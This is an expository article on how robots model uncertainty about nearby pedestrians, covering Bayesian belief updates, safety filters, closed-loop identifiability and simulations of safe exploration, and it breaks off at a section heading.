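# Intrinsic and interactive uncertainty about people in robot planning, and how a robot's actions change what it learns

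## Two things a robot does not know about a nearby person

Robots that move among people, such as hospital delivery carts, assembly-line arms and self-driving cars, have to forecast where those people will be a few seconds ahead. Suppose a wheeled robot and a person are approaching each other in a corridor two metres wide. They are eight metres apart, with the person walking at 1.3 metres per second and the robot rolling at 0.7, so they will meet in four seconds unless one of them moves over. The robot must choose a side and a speed now, and how well its choice works depends on what the person does in those four seconds.

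A robot may not know how a nearby person would walk if the robot weren't there, such as which door they are heading for, how fast they walk, or which wall they like to keep to. It may also not know how the person responds to a robot coming the other way, such as whether they step aside early, keep to their path, or stop and wait. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) call the first *intrinsic uncertainty* and the second *interactive uncertainty*.

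### The planning loop

A planner starts from the joint state, which *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) divides into the states of the world, the robot and the human. In the corridor, these are the walls and doors, plus the position and velocity of each party. Cameras and laser scanners can measure most of this, but not the person's destination or willingness to give way. The planner treats such unknowns as hidden parameters θ and keeps a *belief* about them, which is a probability distribution over their possible values.

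Each time the person does something, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

Here $u_H$ is what the person just did, $u_R$ is what the robot did, and $x$ is the joint state. Values of θ under which the person's action was likely gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person habitually keeping to the north wall or to the south wall. The person then steps north, which people who keep to the north wall do 80 percent of the time and people who keep to the south wall do 20 percent of the time. The probability that this person keeps to the north wall rises from 50 to 80 percent, and a second such step raises it to about 94 percent. Dragan derives the likelihoods by assuming that people are approximately rational, meaning that the probability of a sequence of actions grows exponentially with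 the reward it brings the person.

The likelihood also includes the robot's own action $u_R$, because the person may be responding to it. If the robot had just swerved south, the person's drift north might be a reaction and only weak evidence of habit.

A prediction model forecasts the person's path from the joint state and the belief. The planner then uses a cost function to score candidate movements against that forecast. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni et al., 2026) uses a typical cost function, a weighted sum of the squared distance to the robot's goal, a penalty for intruding on anyone's personal space and a penalty for leaving the workspace. The planner looks for the sequence of speeds and steering angles with the lowest total cost over the next few seconds.

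In *model predictive control* (MPC), the robot executes only the first command in the sequence, observes where everybody now is, and plans again. *Navigating the Crowd* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this 20 times a second, or eighty times during the four seconds in the corridor. Replanning makes up for a good deal of bad forecasting. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. The robot used a crude model of its partner, assuming that the person would follow the jointly optimal plan. Teams still finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed that plan after every target the person reached than when it kept to the original.

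Many systems add a last check between planner and motors. A *safety filter*, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) define it in *The Safety Filter*, monitors the robot while it runs and modifies an intended action when that action could lead to a catastrophic failure. Some filters hand control to a backup controller. Pandya and Liu use another common form, which swaps the planned command for the nearest permissible one:

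$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u \in U_S} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_R^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

where $u_R^{\text{ref}}$ is the command from the planner and $U_S$ is the set of commands that keep the robot within its safety limits. If the planned command is already in the set, nothing changes. The limit in their system depends on closing speed as well as distance, because a robot can be in trouble well before it touches anyone. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit the obstacle yet but is flying at it too fast to turn away.

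Uncertainty about people limits which commands the filter allows. Pandya and Liu compute $U_S$ so that the robot stays safe for any human behaviour within three standard deviations of the forecast, which covers 99.7 percent of cases if the uncertainty model is correct. A vaguer forecast has a larger standard deviation, so it leaves fewer permissible commands. In the corridor, a robot that can barely predict where the person will be in two seconds may have no permissible command except to slow down. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Bounds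 on the person's movement that are too narrow are worse than bounds that are too wide, because the filter will pass commands that it should have stopped.

### The person's next step, in three parts

A simple way to write the forecast is as a sum:

$$x_H(k+1) = f_\theta\big(x_H(k), e(k)\big) + g_\varphi\big(x_H(k), x_R(k)\big) + w(k)$$

The person's next state $x_H(k+1)$ combines their own motion $f$, a reaction $g$ to the robot, and random noise $w$. Their own motion depends only on the person and the surroundings $e$ (including where they want to go), while the reaction also depends on the robot's state $x_R$. The symbols θ and φ stand for unknown numbers in $f$ and $g$. In the corridor, $f$ is the person's walk towards the far door at their usual pace, $g$ is the sidestep they wouldn't have made if the corridor were empty, and $w$ is the sway in their walk.

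Working planners use this form. Trepella and colleagues build on the social force model, a description of crowds in which goals attract people while obstacles and other people repel them. At each step of the forecast their controller changes a pedestrian's velocity by the sum of a driving force, which depends on how that pedestrian is already moving, and a social force, which depends on the poses of robot and pedestrian. The simulated person in Pandya and Liu's work has the same build:

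$$u_H = -K_1(x_H - x_G) + \frac{\gamma}{d^2} K_2 (x_H - x_R)$$

The person accelerates towards a goal $x_G$ and away from the robot. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constant gains, $d$ is the distance between the person and the robot, and γ is the strength of the robot's influence. When the distance doubles, the part of the push that comes from position halves rather than quarters, because $x_H - x_R$ itself grows with distance.

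Pandya and Liu base their definitions on this split. A robot has intrinsic uncertainty when it is still estimating the part of the person's dynamics that does not depend on the robot's state (θ in the sum above), interactive uncertainty when it is estimating the part that does (φ), and *full uncertainty* when it is estimating both. A robot that has watched this person walk the corridor every morning, but has never met them there, has mostly interactive uncertainty. A robot that knows from long experience how people in the building make way for it, and now meets a visitor who could be going to any of six doors, has mostly intrinsic uncertainty. A robot meeting a stranger for the first time will normally have both.

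Pandya and Liu's equations separate the two kinds of uncertainty slightly less clearly than their definitions do. Their robot fits a linear model, $x_H(k+1) = A_H x_H(k) + B_H u_H(k)$, and they count uncertainty about the matrix $A_H$ as intrinsic and uncertainty about $B_H$ as interactive. But $B_H$ multiplies all of $u_H$, which includes both the person's attraction to their goal and their repulsion from the robot. So some of the uncertainty they label interactive is about how strongly the person heads for their goal. The distinction still holds, but this overlap matters when interpreting their simulation results.

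The same split can apply to decisions instead of steps. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, consider a person and a robot who share a set of possible goals, and they separate the goal that the person had in mind from the goal that the person ends up choosing once the robot has picked its own:

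$$p(\theta_H^{\text{post}} \mid o, \theta_R) = \sum_{\theta_H^{\text{prior}}} p(\theta_H^{\text{post}} \mid \theta_H^{\text{prior}}, o, \theta_R)\; p(\theta_H^{\text{prior}} \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is everything observed so far and $\theta_R$ is the robot's goal. The factor $p(\theta_H^{\text{prior}} \mid o)$ represents uncertainty about what the person wanted regardless of the robot, and the factor beside it represents uncertainty about whether the robot's choice will change their mind.

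A sum of separate parts is still a modelling choice, and some models do not allow it. When Pandya and Liu replaced the linear model with a neural network, they could no longer easily tell the two uncertainties apart, because the same weights served both. People also change as they get used to a robot. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues let the person's behaviour depend on the history of the robot's actions, so their robot has to consider how φ, the person's way of reacting, will shift over time.

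### What more data can remove

Intrinsic and interactive uncertainty both concern unknown parameters, and observations can narrow down a parameter. The noise $w$ is a third thing. Pandya and Liu's expression for the uncertainty of the forecast keeps it apart:

$$\Sigma_H(k+1) = \Phi(k)\, \Sigma_{\tilde\theta\tilde\theta}(k)\, \Phi(k)^T + W$$

$\Sigma_H$ is the covariance of the predicted state, roughly how wide the forecast spreads. $\Sigma_{\tilde\theta\tilde\theta}$ is the robot's uncertainty about all the parameters together, and the matrix Φ, which the robot computes from the current situation, converts it into uncertainty about the next step. $W$ is the covariance of the noise, which would remain even if the robot knew every parameter exactly. If a person's walk sways by five centimetres from one step to the next for reasons the model doesn't include, watching them for longer will not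 reduce the forecast's uncertainty below five centimetres.

Statisticians call the leftover randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty and the ignorance about the model *epistemic* uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines the aleatoric kind as randomness that one treats as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework, so the boundary between the two depends on the framework. If the robot's camera can detect that the person is looking at a phone, some of the "random" sway becomes explicable and moves from the aleatoric category to the epistemic. *Intrinsic* often describes the aleatoric kind, as in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), which refers to uncertainty "intrinsic to the randomness of a phenomenon". Pandya and Liu, however, use the word for epistemic uncertainty about a particular person's habits, which the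 robot can resolve by watching that person.

"Data can reduce it" also doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why this matters with a small example. A hidden bit determines the outcome in situation 1 but has no effect in situation 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. All the training data comes from situation 0. More of this data leaves the uncertainty about situation 1 unchanged, but a single observation from situation 1 removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different situation can reduce. If a robot has only watched people walk through empty corridors, its uncertainty about how they react to robots is of the second kind.

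### Forecasts with and without the robot

Prediction models differ in how far they account for the robot's effect on people. Pandya and Liu call a model that leaves out this effect a *human-in-isolation* model, and their examples include a pedestrian predictor that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2009. In the corridor, such a model predicts the same path down the middle whether the robot is rolling towards the person or parked in a side room. This is equivalent to setting $g$ to zero. Pandya, Wang and colleagues call these models *observational* because they treat the robot purely as an observer. The simplest ones assume that people will stand still or keep moving at their current velocity. Stratton and colleagues tested both, among other predictors, with 80 participants.

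A *reaction model* predicts how the person will respond to the robot. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) gives a general version, in which the probability of each action the person might take next depends on the whole history of the interaction and on the robot's next action.

Researchers in autonomous driving make a related distinction between marginal and conditional prediction. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues write the *marginal* prediction as $p(s^B)$, the distribution over road user B's future path, and the *conditional* prediction as $p(s^B \mid s^A)$, the same distribution given a particular future path for A. If A is the robot, the conditional prediction answers the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In the corridor, the marginal prediction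 might give the person an even chance of passing along either wall. Given a plan in which the robot moves to the south wall, the conditional prediction might give the person a 95 percent chance of passing along the north wall. In one traffic example, the forecasting model *MotionLM* (2023) predicts that a pedestrian will stay where they are once it receives the path of a nearby turning vehicle as input.

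The corridor numbers fit together, because a marginal prediction is an average of conditional ones:

$$p(s^B) = \sum_{s^A} p(s^B \mid s^A)\, p(s^A)$$

Suppose robots in the training data took each wall half the time, and people nearly always took the other. Averaged over all encounters, people took each wall half the time, even though each person's choice was close to certain given the robot's. Tolstaya and colleagues measure the difference between the distribution given the robot's choice and the average distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For 95 to 5 against 50 to 50, it is about 0.71 bits. It would be 1 bit if the person's reaction were perfectly predictable and zero if the person ignored the robot.

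A marginal model can use the robot's past movement to predict a person's. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, trained a marginal and a conditional predictor for a human arm and a robot arm reaching for objects on the same table. Both predictors received the last second of both arms' movement, and the only extra input to the conditional one was the robot's plan for the next two seconds. A marginal model can therefore pick up a reaction that has already begun, such as a person edging away from an approaching robot, but only a conditional model can predict how the person's path would differ between two plans that the robot has not started. The planner can query the conditional model once for each manoeuvre under consideration, a use envisaged in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

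Researchers hold three main views on how a planner should handle a person's reaction to the robot. The first is that it should ignore the robot's influence and rely on frequent replanning and the safety filter. Many navigation systems still come close to this, since they train the predictor separately and, as *NavThinker* (2026) notes, treat its output as a fixed input to the planner. The second is that it should plan on a predicted reaction, as Trepella and colleagues do when they compute the pedestrians' paths and the robot's together. The third is that the robot should act partly to learn how the person reacts. Hu and Fisac (2022) take this view in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, using *dual control*, which means choosing actions both for their direct result and for what they will reveal.

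## How the robot's movements determine what it can learn

A robot can learn how a person walks by watching from almost anywhere in the corridor. To learn how the person reacts to it, the robot has to be near enough to cause a reaction. A stripped-down version of the forecast shows how much difference this makes:

$$v_{\text{next}} = a\,v + b\,z + w, \qquad z = \frac{1}{d^2}$$

Here $v$ is the person's current speed, $d$ is their distance from the robot in metres, and $w$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The number $a$ describes the person's own walking, so $a = 1$ means they keep their speed when nobody is near. The number $b$ describes their reaction to the robot, and is positive for someone who hurries to get past it and negative for someone who slows down. Uncertainty about $a$ is intrinsic, and uncertainty about $b$ is interactive.

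Suppose the robot already knows $a$ and makes 20 observations, all at the same distance. Each one measures $bz$ with an error of 0.1. Averaging 20 of them shrinks the error by a factor of √20, and dividing by $z$ turns the average into an estimate of $b$. The standard error is therefore

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{0.1}{z\sqrt{20}}$$

The standard error is about 0.36 at 4 metres and about 0.05 at 1.5 metres. If the true value of $b$ is 0.3, a robot at 1.5 metres can be nearly certain that the person reacts to it, but a robot at 4 metres can't tell. The standard error grows with the square of the distance, so the number of observations needed for a given precision grows with the fourth power. A robot at 4 metres therefore needs about a thousand observations to match the precision of 20 observations at 1.5 metres.

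The same calculation for $a$, with $b$ known, gives $0.1/(v\sqrt{20})$, or about 0.019 for a person walking at 1.2 metres per second. Distance affects this result only through the person's speed $v$, which the robot's presence changes by about a tenth of a metre per second when the robot is 1.5 metres away.

### Measuring reactions in real corridors

The inverse square is an assumption, but an experiment with people gives something close to it. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed 40 volunteers in a hospital corridor 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide. Each volunteer walked up and down alone, then walked past somebody standing in the middle, then met somebody coming the other way. The solo walks fixed the intrinsic part. People's preferred speeds averaged 1.29 metres per second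 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and a walker whose speed was off returned towards the preferred speed with a time constant of about half a second. The researchers then subtracted this part, and a small push from the walls, from the acceleration they measured in the encounters:

$$f_{\text{reaction}} = \frac{dv}{dt} - f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{wall}}$$

The remainder was the reaction to the other person, which weakened exponentially with distance, over a range that grew with closing speed. With the fitted values, someone walking at 1.3 metres per second straight towards a stationary person slows with about 14 percent as much force at 4 metres as at 1.5 metres. An inverse-square law also gives 14 percent.

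Closing speed also affects how strongly people react. By the same formula, a person 4 metres away reacts about 2.4 times as strongly to someone approaching at 0.7 metres per second, the speed of the robot in the corridor, as to someone standing still. A robot that has to stay 4 metres away would therefore learn more by rolling towards the person than by waiting. The direction of approach affects whether people brake or sidestep. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people slowed down mainly when the other person was straight ahead. When the other person was off to one side, they kept their speed and changed direction. A robot that always passes along the wall may therefore learn a lot about sidestepping but almost nothing about braking. These figures describe people reacting to people, and reactions to a robot could differ in strength and range.

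Real walking also varies far more than a single noise term suggests. Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues (2018), in *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions*, recorded about 5 million paths through Eindhoven railway station over six months. They point out that even in a narrow corridor it takes tens of thousands of paths to estimate how much people's positions and speeds fluctuate. Like the Bordeaux team, they modelled undisturbed walking before adding the forces between people. But instead of instructing people, they searched the recordings for people walking alone and pairs walking towards each other, and treated each collection as an experiment.

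This works in a station because people meet head-on there all day, whether or not a researcher needs the data. Encounters with a robot require a robot to be there, and its controller determines how close it and people get. A delivery robot programmed to keep 4 metres from everyone could run for six months and collect no examples of encounters at 1.5 metres.

### When habit and reaction cannot be told apart

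Now suppose the robot knows neither of the two numbers, and that in all 20 observations the person is walking at 1.2 metres per second and the robot is 1.5 metres away. Each observation then measures the same sum, $1.2a + 0.44b$. If the true values are $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the sum is 1.33, but $a = 1.11$ with $b = 0$ and $a = 0.9$ with $b = 0.57$ also give 1.33. More observations of the same kind make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they don't help the robot tell how much of it comes from habit and how much from reaction.

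Varying the speed and the distance does not help if they vary together. Imagine a robot that comes closer to fast walkers and hangs back from slow ones, so that $z = kv$ for some constant $k$. Then

$$a\,v + b\,z = (a + bk)\,v$$

and the robot can learn only $a + bk$, however much the speeds differ.

Control engineers call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether data could determine a parameter even if there were an unlimited amount of it. The problem is common in *closed-loop system identification*, where engineers estimate how a system responds to an input while a controller is choosing that input on the basis of the system's output. Here the person is the system, and the robot is both the controller and the source of the input. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example with the same structure:

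$$y(t) + a\,y(t-1) = b\,u(t-1) + e(t), \qquad u(t) = g\,y(t)$$

Suppose the output $y$ follows $y_t + a y_{t-1} = b u_{t-1} + e_t$, where $u$ is the input and $e$ is noise, and the controller always sets $u_t = g y_t$. Then for any number $c$, the pair $a + cg$ and $b + c$ fits the data exactly as well as the true pair $a$ and $b$, even if $g$ is known. A robot can therefore know its own control program perfectly and still be unable to separate the person's reaction from their habits.

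*Adaptive Control*, a set of lectures (Åström, 2020), illustrates this with a simulation. Each output was 0.9 times the previous output plus 0.5 times the previous input, plus noise, and the controller always set the input to −0.2 times the output. The estimates of the two coefficients did not converge. Substituting the controller's rule into the equation gives 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, so a model in which the previous output counts for 0.8 and the input has no effect fits the data as well as the true model. In the corridor, this would be a human-in-isolation model that forecasts accurately as long as the robot follows its usual rule, even though the person is always reacting to the robot.

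Gustavsson and colleagues describe two ways to solve this problem. The robot can know $a$ beforehand, as it did in the opening example and as the Bordeaux researchers did once they had filmed people walking alone. Or it can switch between two controllers with different values of $g$. In the corridor, the robot could make 10 of its observations at 4 metres and 10 at 1.5 metres. The difference between the two averages then depends only on $b$, and the standard errors are about 0.12 for $b$ and 0.03 for $a$. The estimate of $b$ is less precise than when the robot knows $a$ and makes all 20 observations close up, which gives a standard error of 0.05, but the robot now has separate estimates of $a$ and $b$.

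The condition that data must meet for this to work is *persistent excitation*. For the corridor model, the robot adds up the products of $v$ and $z$ over its observations:

$$M = \sum_t \begin{pmatrix} v_t^2 & v_t z_t \\ v_t z_t & z_t^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It can solve for both numbers if $M$ is positive definite, which fails exactly when $z$ is a constant multiple of $v$ or either is always zero. "Persistent" means that the variation has to continue, so that every sufficiently long stretch of data meets the condition with some fixed margin. *On Regular Regressors in Adaptive Control* (2025) restates the standard result that a learner can make its estimates converge to the true parameters when this holds.

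Engineers also apply the term to the input signal alone, and grade signals by how many parameters they can reveal. In Åström's examples, a step (a jump to a new constant value) is exciting of order 1 and a sine wave is exciting of order 2. Keeping a constant distance is therefore a poor way for a robot to learn about a person. One close approach isn't enough permanently either, because people change and many learning algorithms gradually discount old data to account for this. A robot that came close last month and has kept away since will slowly lose what it learned.

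A robot can supply the missing variation by adding small deliberate changes to its normal movement. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a common class of linear models, the data are informative enough to identify the model if a bounded signal added to the controlled system is exciting of high enough order. In a planner, such a change would be probing, which is an action chosen at least partly because the person's response to it will be informative. Dual control is a way to decide when probing is worthwhile.

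However, meeting the excitation condition does not guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose the robot normally passes people at 2 metres, and makes 10 observations at 1.8 metres and 10 at 2.2. The matrix is positive definite, so in principle the robot can separate $a$ from $b$. But the standard error of $b$ is about 0.44, which is larger than the reaction the robot is trying to measure. To reduce it to 0.1, the robot would need nearly 400 observations at these distances.

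Feedback doesn't always harm learning. Gustavsson and colleagues note that estimates made with feedback can be as accurate as those from an experiment without it, and that the most informative inputs may depend on the output. So a robot can keep responding to people while it learns about them, but it has to respond in more than one way.

In another of their examples, a whole family of different systems produces the same relation between input and output for some combinations of system and controller, so the researcher can't in general confirm after the experiment that the estimated model is the right one. If a robot's prediction errors are small, its model of the person may be accurate in general or only under the robot's current driving style. The robot can't tell which unless it knows which situations its data came from.

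### A reaction mistaken for a habit

A human-in-isolation model avoids the identifiability problem by leaving $b$ out. It estimates a single number, and it always gets an answer. But if the person does react, that answer absorbs the reaction:

$$\hat{a} = a + b\,\frac{\sum v_t z_t}{\sum v_t^2}$$

Suppose again that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, with the person walking at 1.2 metres per second and the robot always 1.5 metres away. The reaction adds 0.13 metres per second to the person's next speed. The model can only account for this increase through $\hat{a}$, which averages 1.11, or 0.11 too high. This estimate implies that the person would speed up by 11 percent at each step even without the robot.

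At 1.5 metres the forecast is right, because the model reproduces the sum the robot has observed. If the robot moves to 4 metres, the person's next speed is about 1.22 metres per second, but the model forecasts 1.33, an error of about 0.11. The robot's uncertainty estimate does not reveal this error, because the standard error for $a$ is only 0.019. The robot will therefore report a narrow range that ends well short of the true value, and more data from 1.5 metres will narrow it further.

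The direction of the error depends on the person. For someone who slows down near robots, with $b = -0.3$, the same calculation gives $\hat{a} = 0.89$. The robot mistakes them for a naturally slow walker and, from 4 metres away, expects them to arrive later than they will. If the robot is deciding whether it has time to cross in front of them, expecting them too early would be safer.

Varying the distance reduces the error and, more usefully, makes it detectable. With half the observations at 1.5 metres and half at 4, $\hat{a}$ is too high by only 0.06. The forecasts are about 0.06 metres per second too low up close and 0.06 too high further away. A designer who plots the errors against distance will see this pattern, which data from a single distance can't show, and can add the missing term.

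Statisticians call this mistake omitted-variable bias. It occurs on a larger scale in recorded traffic and pedestrian data, where a person or program chose the vehicle's movements for particular reasons.

### Pandya and Liu's simulations

Pandya and Liu studied this dependence with a robot that learns about a simulated person while moving around them. The person follows the attraction-and-repulsion rule from the previous section. The robot fits the linear model from that section, $A_H x_H + B_H u_H$, where $A_H$ is the intrinsic part and $B_H$ is the interactive part.

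The robot learns by *recursive least squares*, which updates the estimates after every step instead of refitting the model to all the data. Åström writes the update as

$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + K_t\,\big(y_t - \varphi_t^T\hat\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the forecast error, the difference between what happened, $y_t$, and what the robot expected from its current estimates. The vector $\varphi_t$ holds the quantities that multiply the unknown parameters ($v$ and $z$ in the corridor). The gain $K_t$ determines how much the error changes each parameter's estimate, and it depends on $\varphi_t$ and on how uncertain the robot still is. Suppose the robot starts with a standard deviation of 1 for $b$. A single observation at 1.5 metres cuts this to 0.22, while one at 4 metres cuts it only to 0.85.

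Pandya and Liu compared three exploration strategies in runs of 100 steps from 10 starting conditions. They measured how well the robot predicted the person during the run and its held-out error, the learned model's prediction error in situations not used to fit the model.

When the uncertainty is only intrinsic, the robot knows $B_H$ and only has to estimate $A_H$. Exploring helps little, because $A_H$ multiplies the person's own state, which the robot can observe from any distance. The robot's position affects the estimate of $A_H$ only by changing where the person goes and how fast.

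With interactive uncertainty, a robot that keeps away from the person predicts them well at runtime but has a poor held-out error, so the two measures of success disagree. The corridor model shows how this can happen. The entries below are the typical errors, in metres per second, that the uncertainty about $b$ adds to a forecast. They leave out the noise, which is the same everywhere.

| Where the robot made its 20 observations | Error when forecasting at 1.5 m | Error when forecasting at 4 m |
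|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| 4 m | 0.16 | 0.022 |

If each robot makes forecasts only at the distance where it learned, both have an error of 0.022. The errors are equal because the robot that stays far away has a worse estimate of $b$ but multiplies it by a smaller $z$. When it has to forecast a close encounter, its error is seven times that of the robot that learned close up. A low runtime error is therefore a poor measure of how much a robot has learned, since the robot can achieve it by avoiding the situations in which it would be wrong. An engineer who tunes a delivery robot for prediction accuracy on its own logs could inadvertently reward it for keeping away from people, and then find that it forecasts badly when a narrow doorway forces it close to someone.

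With full uncertainty, the robot also has to separate $A_H$ from $B_H$, and here Pandya and Liu's equations contain the closed-loop problem in a slightly hidden form. When the robot is far away, its push on the person is negligible, and the person's control is just their attraction to the goal, $u_H \approx -K_1(x_H - x_G)$. Substituting this into the linear model gives

$$x_H(k+1) \approx (A_H - B_H K_1)\,x_H(k) + B_H K_1 x_G$$

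The person's goal-seeking acts like the controller in Gustavsson and colleagues' example. From a distance, the robot can learn the combination $A_H - B_H K_1$ and one constant vector, which in general is too little to recover both matrices. If the person picks a new goal, the constant changes and the robot learns a bit more. If the robot comes closer, it adds a push that is not a fixed function of the person's own state, which lets it distinguish the two matrices, as an engineer's probing signal would. So when the robot is unsure of both the person's habits and their reactions, approaching may help it learn about both.

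### The safety filter's part

Pandya and Liu's robot explores under a safety filter that conflicts with its exploration strategy. Under interactive uncertainty, the filter intervened an average of 19.7, 6.3 and 0.9 times with the three strategies. At 19.7 interventions in 100 steps, the robot departs from its exploration plan about a fifth of the time. Since the filter acts on distance and closing speed, the moves it replaces will tend to be the close approaches from which the robot would have learned most about the person's reaction.

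If a robot stays well away from people, the filter never has to intervene, but the robot also learns the least about $b$. A low intervention count, like a low runtime error, can therefore make a robot look competent when it has learned little.

Uncertainty makes the conflict worse, because it widens the filter's margin of three standard deviations. In the corridor model, the standard deviation of the forecast speed combines the noise with the uncertainty about $b$:

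$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.1^2 + z^2\,\sigma_b^2}$$

A robot that starts with $\sigma_b = 1$ must allow for a deviation of 0.35 metres per second at 4 metres. At 1.5 metres it must allow for 1.37 metres per second, which is more than most people's walking speed. The filter is therefore likely to block the robot from moving that close, even though it could learn $b$ quickly there.

The robot can still learn about the person in stages. It learns much less about $b$ from twenty observations at 4 metres than it would up close, but they rule out the most extreme reactions and reduce the margin it needs at 1.5 metres from 1.37 to 0.54 metres per second. Another twenty at 2.5 metres reduce it to 0.35. The noise sets a floor of 0.30, so the robot has removed nearly all of the excess without going closer than 2.5 metres. Pandya and Liu hope safe exploration will achieve roughly this, with a better model of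 the person letting the robot use more of the space and work with the person more effectively there. However, the robot is using observations at 4 and 2.5 metres to draw conclusions about 1.5 metres, and those conclusions are reliable only if reactions still follow $1/d^2$ at that distance.

The severity of the conflict also depends on how far the robot's influence reaches. Pandya and Liu compared people with influence strengths of γ = 30 and γ = 70, and at γ = 70 the person reacts to the robot from beyond the safety distance. Considering only the effect of position, the robot influences a person with γ = 70 as strongly at 2.3 metres as it influences a person with γ = 30 at 1 metre. The robot can then observe substantial reactions from positions where the filter doesn't intervene. If a person reacts only at close range, almost all the informative positions lie inside the zone where the filter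 does intervene. Somebody who is nervous around robots may therefore be easier to learn about than somebody who barely notices them until they are close.

Later work tries to ease the conflict by changing the filter. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, argues that conventional safety filters are too cautious around people because they treat the robot's uncertainty as fixed. They check whether the robot could stay safe if it never learned anything more, even though it will keep observing the person and updating its belief. A *belief-space safety filter* checks the safety of a state that includes the robot's belief as well as positions and velocities, so it accounts for the fact that the robot will know more in a second or two and can respond to what it has learned.

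In Hu's example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, or where they are going. A pedestrian can move along the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway can reach 8 metres per second in one direction. At first the filter guards against both possibilities. When the car's probability for one of them drops below 20 percent, the filter stops guarding against the movements that only that possibility allows, which gives the car more freedom.

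The drawback is that safety now depends on the car's belief being right. In the simulations, an opponent trained to cause trouble learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to evenly split, so the car took longer to work out what kind of opponent it faced. Hu therefore tests the filter in advance on simulated encounters and concentrates on the regions where the car's inference is likely to be reliable. This certified a much larger set of safe states than a standard method that does not distinguish failures of inference from failures of the filter. The evidence so far comes from simulation. For a robot in a corridor, the approach would help most with people who behave consistently enough for the robot to tell from a few observations which kind of person they are.

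### Neural networks and real people

Pandya and Liu also ran their exploration with a neural network instead of the linear model. The network mixes the two uncertainties, so the robot has no separate $b$ whose standard error it could try to reduce.

A network also lacks the fixed formula that lets the simple model generalise from one distance to another. In the corridor model, a thousand observations at 4 metres are as useful as 20 at 1.5 metres, because the formula relates the reaction at one distance to the reaction at the other. A flexible network can fit the data at 4 metres perfectly and still predict almost anything at 1.5 metres, and more data from 4 metres need not change that. In Young's terms, only data from a different situation can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Close approaches are therefore likely to matter more for a network than for the linear model, and a safety filter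 that prevents them is likely to do more harm to what the network learns.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real people. Pandya and Liu's simulated people follow a smooth force law whose form suits the robot's model, but real walkers do things that a linear model can't represent. Moussaïd and colleagues found that a person who meets someone head-on has to choose between passing on the left and passing on the right. A linear model fitted to both choices will forecast a path in between, which may lead straight into the robot. More exploration would not fix this, because the robot would only estimate the parameters of the wrong model more precisely. Ten starting conditions are also few compared with the tens of thousands of encounters that Corbetta and colleagues used for a single type of avoidance.

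In Pandya and Liu's model, $B_H$ also multiplies the person's attraction to their goal, which probably makes the robot's task too easy. A robot on the far side of the room can learn something about $B_H$ by watching the person head for a door, which improves its forecast of how they will react to it. A real person's acceleration towards a door may not reveal how they will respond to a machine. If the two were completely separate, a robot that kept away would learn nothing about reactions. The robot that keeps away still has a poor held-out error even with this help, which suggests that keeping away would be a larger disadvantage outside the simulation.

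The claim that a robot can learn intrinsic behaviour from anywhere holds only if the robot does not change which situations the person gets into. A robot parked in front of the nearer of two doors will see people walk to the other one, and may conclude that they prefer it. *THÖR-MAGNI* (2024), which presents a large set of motion-capture recordings of people moving indoors, suggests that a moving robot may lead people to walk more cautiously and match their motion to the robot's. If so, a robot that is always present never sees how fast they would walk without it. Slow walking also makes each observation less informative. In the corridor model, the standard error of $a$ is inversely proportional to speed, so it doubles if people slow from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second.

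In their model of the station data, Corbetta and colleagues give each pedestrian an intended path, around which the actual steps fluctuate. An approaching person changes both the intended path and the steps. If a robot has the same effect, part of what looks like a person's own plan is already a response to the robot. Watching the person more closely would not reveal the original plan. The robot, or a ceiling camera, would have to observe them while the robot is somewhere else, as the Bordeaux researchers did when they first filmed each volunteer alone.

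## The case for leaving the robot's influence out of the model

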